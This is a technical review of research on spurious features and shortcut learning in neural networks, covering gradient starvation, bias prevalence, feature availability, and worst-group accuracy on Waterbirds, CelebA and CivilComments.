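Networks might rely on spurious features even if Premise 2 were completely false. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for the causes that remain after the usual explanations are removed. In their tasks, the core feature predicts the label perfectly, and a linear classifier can use it. The spurious feature takes only two values, such as a green or yellow background, and sometimes predicts the wrong label. The classifier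 does not need the spurious feature, but gradient descent uses it anyway, for two reasons.

One is what they call a geometric skew. Given enough time, gradient descent on a linear classifier tends towards the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, which is equivalent to separating the examples by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. As a dataset grows, it includes more awkward examples, and a classifier needs larger weights to separate them all. Suppose that most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The exceptions are few and include few awkward examples, so small weights on the animal's shape are enough to separate them. The classifier can keep its total weight down by using the background for the majority and these small weights for the exceptions.

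Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on the resulting weight of the background, $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to classify only the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to classify the whole dataset by shape. Then

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\mathrm{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the background's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers an example's score by at least 1.2, enough to turn a correct answer with a margin of 1 into a wrong one. If exceptions are about as common as ordinary cases, $r$ is close to 1 and the weight must be close to zero.

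The other reason is a statistical skew, which appears even in a dataset with four distinct points where the widest-gap boundary ignores the spurious feature. Suppose each feature is either +1 or −1, and the spurious one matches the label 90% of the time. In the first steps of training, all examples contribute about equally to the weight updates, so the core feature receives an update of 1 and the spurious feature receives $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Later steps slowly undo this, but the updates shrink as the predictions improve, so the spurious feature's share declines only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. Halving that share requires roughly squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

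In this small example, merely reversing the cue doesn't reduce accuracy, because the core weight of 1 is larger than the spurious weight of 0.8. The classifier errs only if the cue also becomes stronger. But Nagarajan and colleagues found practical effects in neural networks. They made a balanced dataset by adding a matching cue to one copy of each image and a contrary cue to another, then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication leaves the geometry unchanged, so any difference had to come from the statistical skew. When the cue changed, networks trained on the skewed set did worse than those trained on the balanced set, both with handwritten digits and with CIFAR-10 photographs. In a separate test, they added a coloured line to each CIFAR-10 photograph, with the colour correlated with the class. A standard image network lost at least 10% of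 its accuracy when that correlation broke.

Whether these results count against simplicity bias depends on how simplicity is defined. Both features need only one straight boundary, so neither is simpler by Shah and colleagues' measure. By description length, a background with two possible values is probably simpler than the shape of a cow, and the geometric skew could be one way a preference for simplicity operates. The four-point dataset is a clearer counterexample because its two features are equally simple on any reasonable measure.

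Qiu and colleagues reach a related conclusion by controlling the complexity of both the core and the spurious feature. Their inputs are strings of bits. In one version, the core feature is the parity of ten bits and the spurious feature is the parity of fewer bits, which makes it easier to learn. In another, both features are "staircase" functions, in which learning a simple part helps a network learn the next part. Staircase functions may be a better model of natural images, since the learning curves for the two look more alike.

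Simpler spurious features slowed the learning of the core feature more, but one almost as complex as the core feature still slowed it substantially. Part of the reason is that once a network has learned the spurious feature, most examples produce little error. If the two features agree in a share $\lambda$ of examples, the training signal for the core feature is multiplied by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is 0.36 when $\lambda$ is 0.9 and about 0.04 when it is 0.99.

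Given unlimited fresh data, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at 0.99, but the damage lasts when data is limited. Qiu and colleagues made a harder version of the stacked images, in which the core task was to tell cats from dogs and the spurious half showed a truck or a car. The network's answers had a correlation of 0.70 with the core feature (85% accuracy) when the halves were uncorrelated, and 0.375 (about 69% accuracy) when the halves agreed 95% of the time. An ordinary photograph used as the cue therefore caused a serious loss, though a much smaller one than the digits, which reduced accuracy to chance.

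### Are natural spurious features simpler?

Few researchers have measured this directly. Some of the best evidence comes from Murali and colleagues, who studied chest drains in X-rays of patients with collapsed lungs. They compared patients with drains and patients without them to the same group of healthy patients, and again recorded the layer, out of 121, at which the network's prediction settled. The average was layer 53 with drains and layer 75 without. The network also ranked sick patients above healthy ones 94% of the time when the sick patients had drains and 74% of the time when they didn't. Patients with drains may differ in other ways too, such as how far the lung had collapsed. Still, the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks, as premise 2 would predict.

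The researchers found a similar pattern in natural photographs of cows and birds, which they selected so that 90% of the training images showed cows on grass or birds on water. The network scored 97.2% in training and 59.9% on test images with the backgrounds reversed. Training on a balanced selection raised the test score to 80.2% and moved the predictions to later layers. So the background was easier to use than the animal, but the network did not use the background alone, since it would then have scored far below 59.9%.

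Results from Qiu and colleagues are more mixed. To test how easily the core and spurious features can each be predicted from a trained network's internal representation, they refitted the last layer on balanced data to predict one or the other. The scores below are correlations, so 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked images | 0.80 (vehicle) | 1.00 (digit) |
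| Waterbirds | 0.83 (bird) | 0.83 |
| CelebA | 0.81 (hair colour) | 0.58 (gender) |

The spurious feature was clearly easier to read than the core feature only in the stacked images. In Waterbirds, which researchers made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, the two were equally easy to read. In CelebA, the only one of the three with unaltered photographs, the core feature was easier. This is an imperfect measure of simplicity, because the networks had already trained on the core label, which rewards representing the core feature well. But the same was true of the stacked images, where the digit, the spurious feature, was still easier to read.

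For language models, description length allows a more direct comparison. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used it to measure how easily a model can extract each feature, and tested whether this predicts which one it will use. In their simplest experiment, the inputs were sequences of numbers and the spurious cue was the presence of a 2. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, the network needed counterexamples to the cue in only 0.1% of the training data to stop relying on it. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which is far harder to extract, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples were common. Lovering and colleagues found the same trend in pretrained language models judging whether sentences were grammatical.

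*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied this measure to ten pairs of features in tasks about sentiment and toxicity. For GPT-2, the spurious feature's description length ranged from about a fifth of the core feature's to more than five times as much. It was shorter in five pairs and longer in the other five. This shows that a spurious feature can be either simpler or more complex than the core feature, but because researchers chose the pairs, the even split doesn't estimate how often spurious features are simpler in ordinary text.

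Known examples such as chest drains have a similar limitation, because researchers usually discover a spurious feature after a network has used it and failed. A complex spurious feature that networks didn't use would rarely attract attention, so a list of famous shortcuts will contain too many simple ones. Complex features that do cause failures may also be harder to find, since a camera site's signature is less obvious than a tube in an X-ray.

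In some datasets, the spurious cue can't be clearly separated from the core feature. Qiu and colleagues point to MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and CivilComments, where it is to recognise toxic comments. A negative word may be a spurious cue in such data, but removing it can change what the sentence means. The word is then part of the evidence for the correct label, so researchers can't measure the complexity of the core feature separately.

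## How well cues predict the label in planted and in natural data

Premise 3 is that the simple, spurious features predict the training labels about as well as the core features do. In the stacked images, the digit always matched the label. A cue that is right 95% of the time leaves a network with much more to learn than a cue that is always right.

### What a perfect cue leaves to learn

Take a task with two equally common labels and a cue that points to the correct one with probability $p$. The best a model can do with this cue alone is to give the label it points to a probability of $p$. The model is then off by $1-p$ when the cue is right and by $p$ when the cue is wrong. Averaged over all examples, this error, or residual, is

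$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, under which each example pushes the network's score up or down by exactly its residual. The formula therefore gives the push left for learning other features once the network has learned the cue. Before the network has learned anything, the residual is 0.5.

| How often the cue is right | Average residual | Share of the initial push |
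|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 99% | 0.020 | 4% |
| 95% | 0.095 | 19% |
| 90% | 0.18 | 36% |
| 70% | 0.42 | 84% |

The last column equals the factor $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ that Qiu and colleagues found in their parity experiments. Only a perfect cue can bring the residual to zero. With a 70% cue, most of the initial training signal for learning the core feature remains.

The loss of this push has a name, gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for a case in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. The frequent feature uses up the gradient, and the network learns the rare one more slowly. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed this into a general theory. They give each feature a strength $s$ and write $z^*$ for the network's response to it at the end of training.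 Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

meaning that making feature 1 stronger leaves the network responding less to feature 2. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked, in networks wide enough to behave almost like linear models.

Their simplest experiment shows that the cues a network uses can depend on whether a simple rule separates the classes perfectly. The data are points on a plane in two classes, and both horizontal and vertical position help to separate them. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both positions. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could barely separate them, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different training algorithm and the usual penalties against overfitting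 made no difference.

Starvation, like simplicity bias in general, can help as well as harm. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A reader who follows the arrows never has to learn chess, although every page contains the information needed to learn it.

### Exceptions help only if the network cannot memorise them

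When a cue is imperfect, the examples that contradict it account for half of the total residual, however few they are. If the cue is right 95% of the time, one example in twenty contradicts it, but each of these has a residual of 0.95, against 0.05 for each of the others. A network can remove the half that comes from these exceptions by memorising them, without learning the core feature.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, trained a model on an artificial version of the cow and camel task. The background matched the animal in 90% of training examples, and its signal was five times as large as the animal's. When the inputs contained only these two features, the model learned the background first, then shifted to the animal to fit the exceptions, and classified new exceptions correctly. When each example also had its own random details, the model used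 them to memorise the exceptions, which brought the training loss to zero, and it kept following the background on new examples.

They also prove a version of this for linear models. With enough random detail and an easy enough cue, the model gets every training example right but follows the cue on all new ones, even if the cue is right only slightly more than half the time. This extreme result holds only in the limit where the dataset is infinitely large and the cue is much easier to learn than the random details. Still, it means the residual shows how much a network could gain by learning something else, but not what it will learn. Photographs are full of incidental detail, so memorisation is a real possibility in natural data.

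*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) laid textures over CIFAR-10 photographs and varied how well the texture predicted the label early in training. The same visible texture did less harm when it was less predictive at that stage. Degrading the image did not reliably help if the texture still predicted the label. Later training on data rich in the shortcut could quickly undo the benefit of lower early predictiveness.

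### Measuring the bias in real datasets

Kuang and colleagues measured how strong natural cues are. They treat each value of a spurious attribute, such as "water" or "land", as a separate feature, because one value may say much more about the label than another. A feature's bias magnitude is the divergence between the overall distribution of labels and the distribution among examples that have the feature:

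$$\rho^*_a = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y \mid a)\big).$$

It is zero if knowing the feature says nothing about the label. For two equally common labels and a feature that goes with one of them with probability $p$, it works out as

$$\rho^*_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big[4p(1-p)\big].$$

This gives 0.83 nats at 95% and 0.02 nats at 60%. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The 95% cue is about forty times as strong as the 60% cue on this scale, and a perfect cue has infinite magnitude. The expression in brackets is twice the residual, so a cue with a large magnitude leaves little to learn.

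Bias prevalence is the share of examples that carry any feature whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues report a prevalence of 1 for existing benchmarks, meaning that every example carries a biased feature. In COCO, a large collection of internet photographs, they looked at the link between men and skateboards and report a prevalence of 0.08. In COMPAS, a table of scores from a commercial algorithm that estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend, they looked at the link between race and risk score and report 0.15.

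Of the two natural datasets, COCO can contain cues that are strong but rare, such as a skateboard, which few photographs show. The cues in COMPAS are both rare and weak.

### Why high prevalence takes special conditions

Kuang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect low prevalence in natural data. They consider a binary label and a binary spurious attribute, and ask under what conditions both values of the attribute would be strongly biased.

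First, the label and the attribute must be about equally common. If water nearly always means a water bird and land nearly always means a land bird, there must be about as many pictures of water as of water birds. The match becomes exact only as the bias approaches its maximum. If 10% of the pictures show water birds and both values reach 90% of the maximum possible bias, the bounds in the proof require water to appear in between 9% and 11% of pictures. At 50% of the maximum, the range widens to between 5% and 18%.

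Second, the two values of the label must be about equally common. Otherwise, the common value of the attribute adds little to a prediction based on the overall frequencies. If 99% of people in a set of photographs are not skateboarders, learning that a photograph contains no skateboard barely changes the prediction. The table applies their formulas to a label and an attribute that are equally rare, with the bias held at 90% of its maximum.

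| Share of examples with the rare label, and with the rare cue | Magnitude of the rare cue | Magnitude of its absence | Prevalence at threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.85 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 1% | 2.23 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Skewed labels lower prevalence, but at this level of bias the skew has to be large. Even when a label applies to only one example in ten, every example stays above the threshold. The argument is also weaker for datasets with the same number of images in every class, such as CIFAR-10.

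### How far to trust the low figures

The figures of 0.08 and 0.15 are weak evidence about natural data in general. Each describes one pair of attributes in one dataset, and one of the datasets is tabular, not images. Earlier researchers had singled out both pairs as biased, so a randomly chosen pair would probably show even less bias. But a photograph without a skateboard can still contain another cue, which measuring only skateboards would miss.

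One of Kuang and colleagues' own natural examples, however, shows the same pattern as the planted benchmarks. In CelebA, they found that each value of one attribute, heavy makeup or gender, occurs mostly with one value of the other. Two other tables, on income and credit, did not show this pattern.

The threshold also misses moderately predictive cues. With two equally common labels, a magnitude of 0.1 corresponds to a cue that is right about 71% of the time. A cue that is right 70% of the time therefore counts as no bias, though a model that relied on it alone would fall from 70% accuracy to 50% once the cue stopped predicting the label.

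Models do learn weak biases, but Kuang and colleagues' experiments with ordinary training help to separate learning a bias from being badly harmed by it. They built versions of two ten-class benchmarks, one of digits with background colour as the cue and one of CIFAR-10 objects with the type of image corruption as the cue. The table gives accuracy on test images whose cue points to the wrong class, except in the last row, which gives average accuracy.

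| Cue in the training data | Digits | CIFAR-10 objects |
|---|---|---|
| All ten colours or corruptions, each right 98% of the time | 48.5% | 29.4% |
| Only one of them, right 98% of the time | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| All ten, each right 50% of the time | 91.1% | 62.5% |
| None | 94.1% | 67.9% |

Making the cue weaker or rarer removed most of the harm. A cue that was right half the time, which is five times better than chance with ten classes, caused a drop of about 3 points on the digits and 5 on the objects. This is some of the most direct evidence that planted cues overstate the harm, because the images and cues stay the same and only their correlation changes. By Kuang and colleagues' formula, even this weak cue has a magnitude of about 0.37, well above the 0.1 threshold they applied to natural data. The networks were also large enough to memorise exceptions, so Bayat and colleagues' worst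 case does not seem to be the usual one when cues are weak.

### Rare cues can still be learned

Even a rare cue can still influence a model if it never appears with any other label. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a small pattern to a handful of training images from one class, such as zeros in MNIST. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose noticeably. For one random-noise pattern, one to three marked training images out of 50,000 or more were enough for a clear effect.

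They repeated the experiment without planting a pattern, using NICO++, a dataset that labels photographs by both object and setting. They removed every training photograph with a particular setting, such as autumn, then put back a few that all showed the same object. In five of nine trials, putting back ten photographs, less than 0.02% of the training set, significantly increased how often the network mistook other objects in that setting for that object. Pretraining the network on ImageNet did not prevent this.

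These cues are rare, but every training image that contains one has the label it predicts. The residual calculation does not cover them well, because it assumes a cue that is present in every example. Accuracy on unmodified test images hardly changed, but accuracy on images with the pattern began to drop further once about 10 to 100 training images were marked. How common a cue is in the training data therefore limits the harm it can do on similar data, but not the harm it can do if it later becomes common.

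### When an easy cue beats a better one

The main reply to the argument from weak natural cues is that a network may prefer a less predictive cue if it is more available (easier to use). Hermann and colleagues set out to separate the effects of predictiveness and availability. Availability is harder to define than predictiveness, which is easy to measure. *Sometimes less is more* lists several rival definitions of a simple feature, including one that varies slowly across inputs and one that a linear classifier can decode from an untrained network.

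Hermann and colleagues built data in which they could set each feature's availability directly. Each example starts from two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Both are noisy signals of the label, and the amount of overlap between the classes determines how predictive each one is. They then turned the two numbers into a list of 100 inputs. They could make a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger factor, or less available by passing it through several layers of a random network, which a model would have to undo.

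Because the two features are correlated, even the best possible classifier for the data would rely somewhat on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined a network's shortcut bias as how much more it relies on the shortcut than that classifier does.

The core feature was set to predict the label correctly 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever feature was more available. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as large, networks still relied on it more than they should have. Deeper networks showed more of this bias, and networks without a nonlinear step between layers showed little.

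Their theory explains the trade-off for a very wide network with one hidden layer. It uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Let $a$ be a feature's availability and let $\mu$ be the distance of each class from the midpoint between them, which grows with predictiveness. For networks with the common ReLU activation, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

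$$a_s\,\mu_s > a_c\,\mu_c.$$

Greater availability can therefore make up for lower predictiveness. If the core feature is right 90% of the time, then under this rule a model prefers a shortcut that is right 85% of the time when the shortcut is about 1.2 times as available. The ratio is 2.4 for a shortcut that is right 70% of the time and about 5 for one that is right 60% of the time. For linear networks, the theory predicts no preference.

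The rule is better at predicting which feature dominates than how strongly it dominates. Hermann and colleagues derived it by assuming very little variation within each class and replacing the kernel with a simpler approximation. They measured sensitivity through the derivatives of the network's output with respect to availability, and found no difference between the two features until the ninth derivative.

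### Availability in images

Hermann and colleagues tested the effect of size using images of a circle and a square whose colours each helped predict the label. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, a standard image network relied more on the circle's colour, even though it predicted the label less well than the square's. The same effect might explain why networks rely on backgrounds.

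The researchers then used Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, the bird matched the label 99% of the time, and they varied how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than it would for the best possible classifier. Networks trained to predict whether CelebA faces were labelled "attractive" relied too much on whether the person was smiling.

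Hermann and colleagues concluded from this excess that the background and the smile were more available. But their Waterbirds networks started from random weights and saw only about 1,200 training images, which may have been too few to learn what distinguishes water birds from land birds. The best possible classifier in the comparison receives the bird's category directly. Poor information about the bird could also explain the excess on Waterbirds, because it would make even a learner with no preference for easy features rely on the background.

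Their experiments on the backgrounds are harder to explain away. Networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, or when they removed patches of the background, turned it grey, blurred it or added noise. None of these changes altered the background's correlation with the label. The effects also appeared when they trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, though pretraining reduced the reliance on the background. Some of the changes remove information as well as making it harder to use, but enlarging a bird or greying a lake seems unlikely to make water hard to recognise.

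### A second analysis with kernels

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied a different source of availability, the number of examples that share a feature. They split the network's output into patterns across the data, called eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The error along pattern $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $t$ is training time and $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue, so the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. In a linear network trained on clusters of examples, the patterns that belong to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. For example, if most cows in the data stand on grass, the network learns the pattern for that cluster first.

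The larger clusters also keep more influence after training has finished. If the centres of the clusters point in unrelated directions and lie at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster with a share $\pi$ of the data gets a weight of

$$w = \frac{\pi}{v + \pi},$$

where $v$ is the average variance within the clusters. With $v = 0.5$, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47, and one with 5% gets 0.09. With $v = 0.01$, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so size hardly matters. Lim and colleagues argue that real clusters are spread out, and that Hermann and colleagues' assumption of little variation is therefore risky. For the question of prevalence, their formula implies that a cue shared by few examples should have less influence than one shared by nearly all of them.

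They also tested ordinary image networks on Waterbirds and CelebA, and measured a label's availability by its alignment with the strongest patterns of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For each dataset, they defined a "shortcut label" to match a trained network's predictions. Under the Waterbirds shortcut label, a bird counts as a water bird only if it is one and also appears over water. This label agreed with the true label on 98.7% of training images and was more available than the true label.

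This gives Hermann and colleagues' account only modest support. The researchers built the shortcut label from what the network had learned, so it was partly guaranteed to fit the network well. The gap in availability was also small. For Waterbirds under the usual loss, it averaged 0.015 over five runs, with a reported spread of 0.045. Availability also rose when Lim and colleagues made the shortcut more predictive, so their measure doesn't fully separate availability from predictiveness.

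Pretraining could reverse the result, so whether a network relies on an easy cue over a more predictive one depends on what it has learned before. Lim and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from cats in data where most cats were dark and most dogs were light. A network that started from random weights relied on colour. A network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, relied on the animal itself, which was then the more available cue.

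### Many weak cues at once

Planted benchmarks usually have one cue that is distinct from the other features. A natural photograph of a cow may contain grass, a fence, daylight, a green tint and a low horizon, each of which weakly predicts the label. This overlap, or redundancy, among cues changes the argument about premise 3 in several ways.

Several weak cues can together predict the label well. Suppose a dataset has 15 spurious cues, each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. A model that follows the majority of the cues is right 95% of the time. The best model that uses all 15 leaves an average residual of about 0.08, compared with 0.42 for one cue alone. Measured one at a time, each cue would fall below Kuang and colleagues' threshold of 0.1, so the dataset would have a prevalence of zero, even though learning to recognize the animal would improve only slightly on the predictions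 a network could make from the cues together.

Rare cues raise the same problem, because the low prevalence of one pair of attributes is a poor guide to how many images contain some usable shortcut. Suppose a dataset has ten cues that occur independently, each in 8% of images, like the biased feature in COCO. About 57% of the images would then contain at least one cue. With 50 such cues, the figure would be 98%.

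Redundancy can also make a single cue easier to learn. Hermann and colleagues treat repeating a feature across the input as one way to amplify it, because the network can then draw the same signal from many inputs. Yang and colleagues found that networks generally learned patterns spread over the whole image more readily than small patterns in a corner. A background such as grass is both large and repetitive, since each patch gives much the same information. But repetition does not guarantee that a network will use a cue. In Shah and colleagues' data, 49 slab coordinates each gave the correct label, and the network still used the single linear coordinate.

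However, a model that spreads its reliance over many cues is less fragile. The table continues the 15-cue example and shows how accurate a majority vote of the cues is after some of them stop predicting the label.

| Cues that no longer predict the label | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 1 of 15 | 94% |
| 5 of 15 | 86% |
| All 15 | 50% |

A single planted cue that correctly predicted the label 95% of the time would give the same accuracy in training, but accuracy would drop to 50% as soon as the cue stopped predicting the label. In natural data, the same reliance on spurious features can therefore reduce accuracy by 1 to 45 percentage points, depending on how many cues fail at once.

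The calculation assumes that cues are independent, but real ones are often related. Grass, daylight and a green tint tend to appear together because the photos were taken outdoors. Each related cue adds less information, so 15 of them would predict the label with less than 95% accuracy. They are also more likely to fail together, for example when somebody photographs a cow in a barn. The more closely related the cues in a dataset are, the more they behave like the single cue in a planted benchmark.

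Researchers lack good tools for measuring such bundles. Lim and colleagues found that their measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present. In a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, the network's test predictions matched the background label better than the true label, even though the network learned the background more slowly early in training. A measure that ranks cues by how fast a network learns them would have ranked the background too low.

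## Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments: benchmarks between planted and natural

Much of the research on spurious features uses Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, which are more natural than stacked digits but less natural than an ordinary collection of photographs. Each contains real photographs or comments, but researchers chose the task, the spurious feature and the scoring method, and in Waterbirds they also planted the correlation.

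### How the datasets are made

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto photographs of an ocean, a lake or one of two kinds of forest. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as water birds and all other species as land birds. In the training set, they put 95% of each class on the matching background. The birds and scenes are real, but the correlation between them is planted and its strength was chosen. The test set is contrived too, with half of each class on water and half on land.

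In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond people, and gender is the spurious feature. The photographs and the correlation are both natural, since 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. Only the choice of these two traits, from the many labelled in the dataset, is contrived.

CivilComments is a benchmark for recognising toxic comments, built from real posts on online forums. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for natural distribution shifts, includes 450,000 of these comments. Crowdworkers labelled each one for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities, such as female, black or Muslim. A coarse version of the identity labels records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight. Mentioning an identity is the spurious feature. The text and the correlation are natural, but the toxicity and identity labels are human judgements.

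The group sizes below come from Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. (Their table swaps the names of the two kinds of bird, so the names here follow Sagawa and colleagues' construction.)

| Dataset | Training examples in each group |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3,498 land birds on land; 184 land birds on water; 1,057 water birds on water; 56 water birds on land |
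| CelebA | 71,629 women and 66,874 men who are not blond; 22,880 blond women; 1,387 blond men |
| CivilComments (coarse) | 148,186 non-toxic comments without an identity and 90,337 with one; 12,731 toxic comments without an identity and 17,784 with one |

The spurious features differ greatly in how well they predict the label. In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. In CelebA, using gender alone is no more accurate than always predicting "not blond", which is right 85% of the time, because most women, like most men, are not blond. In CivilComments, the best guess is likewise "not toxic" whether or not a comment mentions an identity.

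Applying Kuang and colleagues' formula for bias magnitude to these counts gives 0.96 nats for a water background, 0.18 for being male and 0.01 for mentioning an identity, which is far below their threshold of 0.1. Premise 3, that the spurious feature predicts the labels about as well as the core feature, therefore holds clearly only in Waterbirds, where researchers set up the correlation.

### Worst-group accuracy

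A group $g$ is usually a combination of label and spurious feature, such as blond men. If $p_g$ is a group's share of the data, the two common metrics are

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g \Pr[f(x) = y \mid g], \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \Pr[f(x) = y \mid g].$$

For Waterbirds, researchers take $p_g$ from the training set because the test set has a different mix of groups. The full version of CivilComments has 16 overlapping groups, one for toxic and one for non-toxic comments about each of eight identities. *WILDS* separates the labels because a model could be equally accurate for two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other.

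The table shows results for ordinary training (ERM) from three papers. All of them started from pretrained networks.

| Dataset | Average, *Last Layer Re-Training* | Worst group, same networks | Worst group, Sagawa and colleagues | Worst group, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% | 74.9% | 60.0% | 85.5% |
| CelebA | 95.3% | 46.9% | 41.1% | 79.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% | 55.6% | not tested | 61.3% |

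The CelebA network in the first two columns misclassifies about one in 21 photographs on average, but more than half of those in its worst group, blond men. Blond men make up less than 1% of the data, so classifying all of them correctly would raise average accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

The choice of metric also affects how severe the failure on stacked images appears. A network that uses only the digit has an average accuracy of 50% after shuffling, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it gets every mismatched pair wrong.

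Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on training details that have little effect on average accuracy. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% after long training with standard settings. With a strong penalty on large weights, the average was 95.7% and the worst-group accuracy 21.3%. After a single pass through the data, the average was 93.8% and the worst-group accuracy 6.7%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got much higher worst-group scores, partly because they chose the settings and the stopping point using worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. When they chose without group labels, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points across these three datasets and MultiNLI.

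A single worst-group figure for ERM is therefore a poor measure of the harm of simplicity bias. Small groups also make the figure less certain. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group figures have a standard error of nearly four points.

### Simplicity or scarcity

A network could fail on blond men because gender is easier to learn than hair colour, or because the training data contain so few blond men. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give a formula that helps to separate a label's rarity from its correlation with a spurious attribute $a$:

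$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core feature, the second is the effect of the attribute, and the third is how common the label is. If the attribute depends on the core feature only through the label, we can calculate the last two as odds from the group counts alone. In CelebA, people who are not blond outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1. Among men the ratio is 48 to 1, so knowing that someone is male multiplies the odds that they are not blond by 8.4.

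| Smallest group | Odds against its label overall | Further factor from the spurious feature | Combined odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 3.3 to 1 | 19 | 62 to 1 |
| Blond men | 5.7 to 1 | 8.4 | 48 to 1 |
| Toxic comments without an identity | 7.8 to 1 | 1.5 | 12 to 1 |

These odds alone could cause many of the errors on CelebA. When a photograph leaves some doubt about hair colour, a classifier that maximises accuracy should call a man blond only if his hair looks at least 48 times as typical of blond people as of others. For a woman, a ratio of about three is enough. Even a perfect learner with no preference for simple features would therefore misclassify a larger share of blond men than of blond women.

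There is also little sign that gender is the simpler feature. Qiu and colleagues found hair colour easier to read from a trained network than gender. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) found that gender became harder to read from many networks as they trained on CelebA. Premise 2, that the spurious feature is the simpler one, therefore looks doubtful for CelebA, even though ERM usually has its lowest worst-group accuracy there.

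*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* reports a more direct test on Waterbirds. The researchers reversed the task, so the network had to recognise the background and the bird became the spurious feature.

| Training images in which bird and background match | Worst group, predicting the bird | Worst group, predicting the background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 93.2% |
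| 95% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 36.1% |

With the task reversed, the bird misled the networks about as much as the background had in the original task. If the usual failure on Waterbirds arose because backgrounds are simpler than birds, the reversal should have removed most of it. However, these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, mostly to recognise objects, so birds may have been unusually easy for them. Hermann and colleagues' networks, which started from random weights, relied on the background more than its predictiveness justified.

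Balancing the groups helps to show whether a network does badly on a group because it has few examples or because other groups outnumber it. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues randomly discarded examples until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. Worst-group accuracy nevertheless rose from 85.5% to 89.1% on Waterbirds, from 79.7% to 85.6% on CelebA and from 61.3% to 71.8% on CivilComments. The balanced Waterbirds set still had only 56 water birds on land, so their absolute number cannot have been the whole problem, and the network did better because the other groups no longer outnumbered them.

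*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a version of this for a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. Balancing reduces the worst group's error when the data are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme examples are fairly common. This fits Nagarajan and colleagues' geometric skew, which shrinks as the groups become more equal in size.

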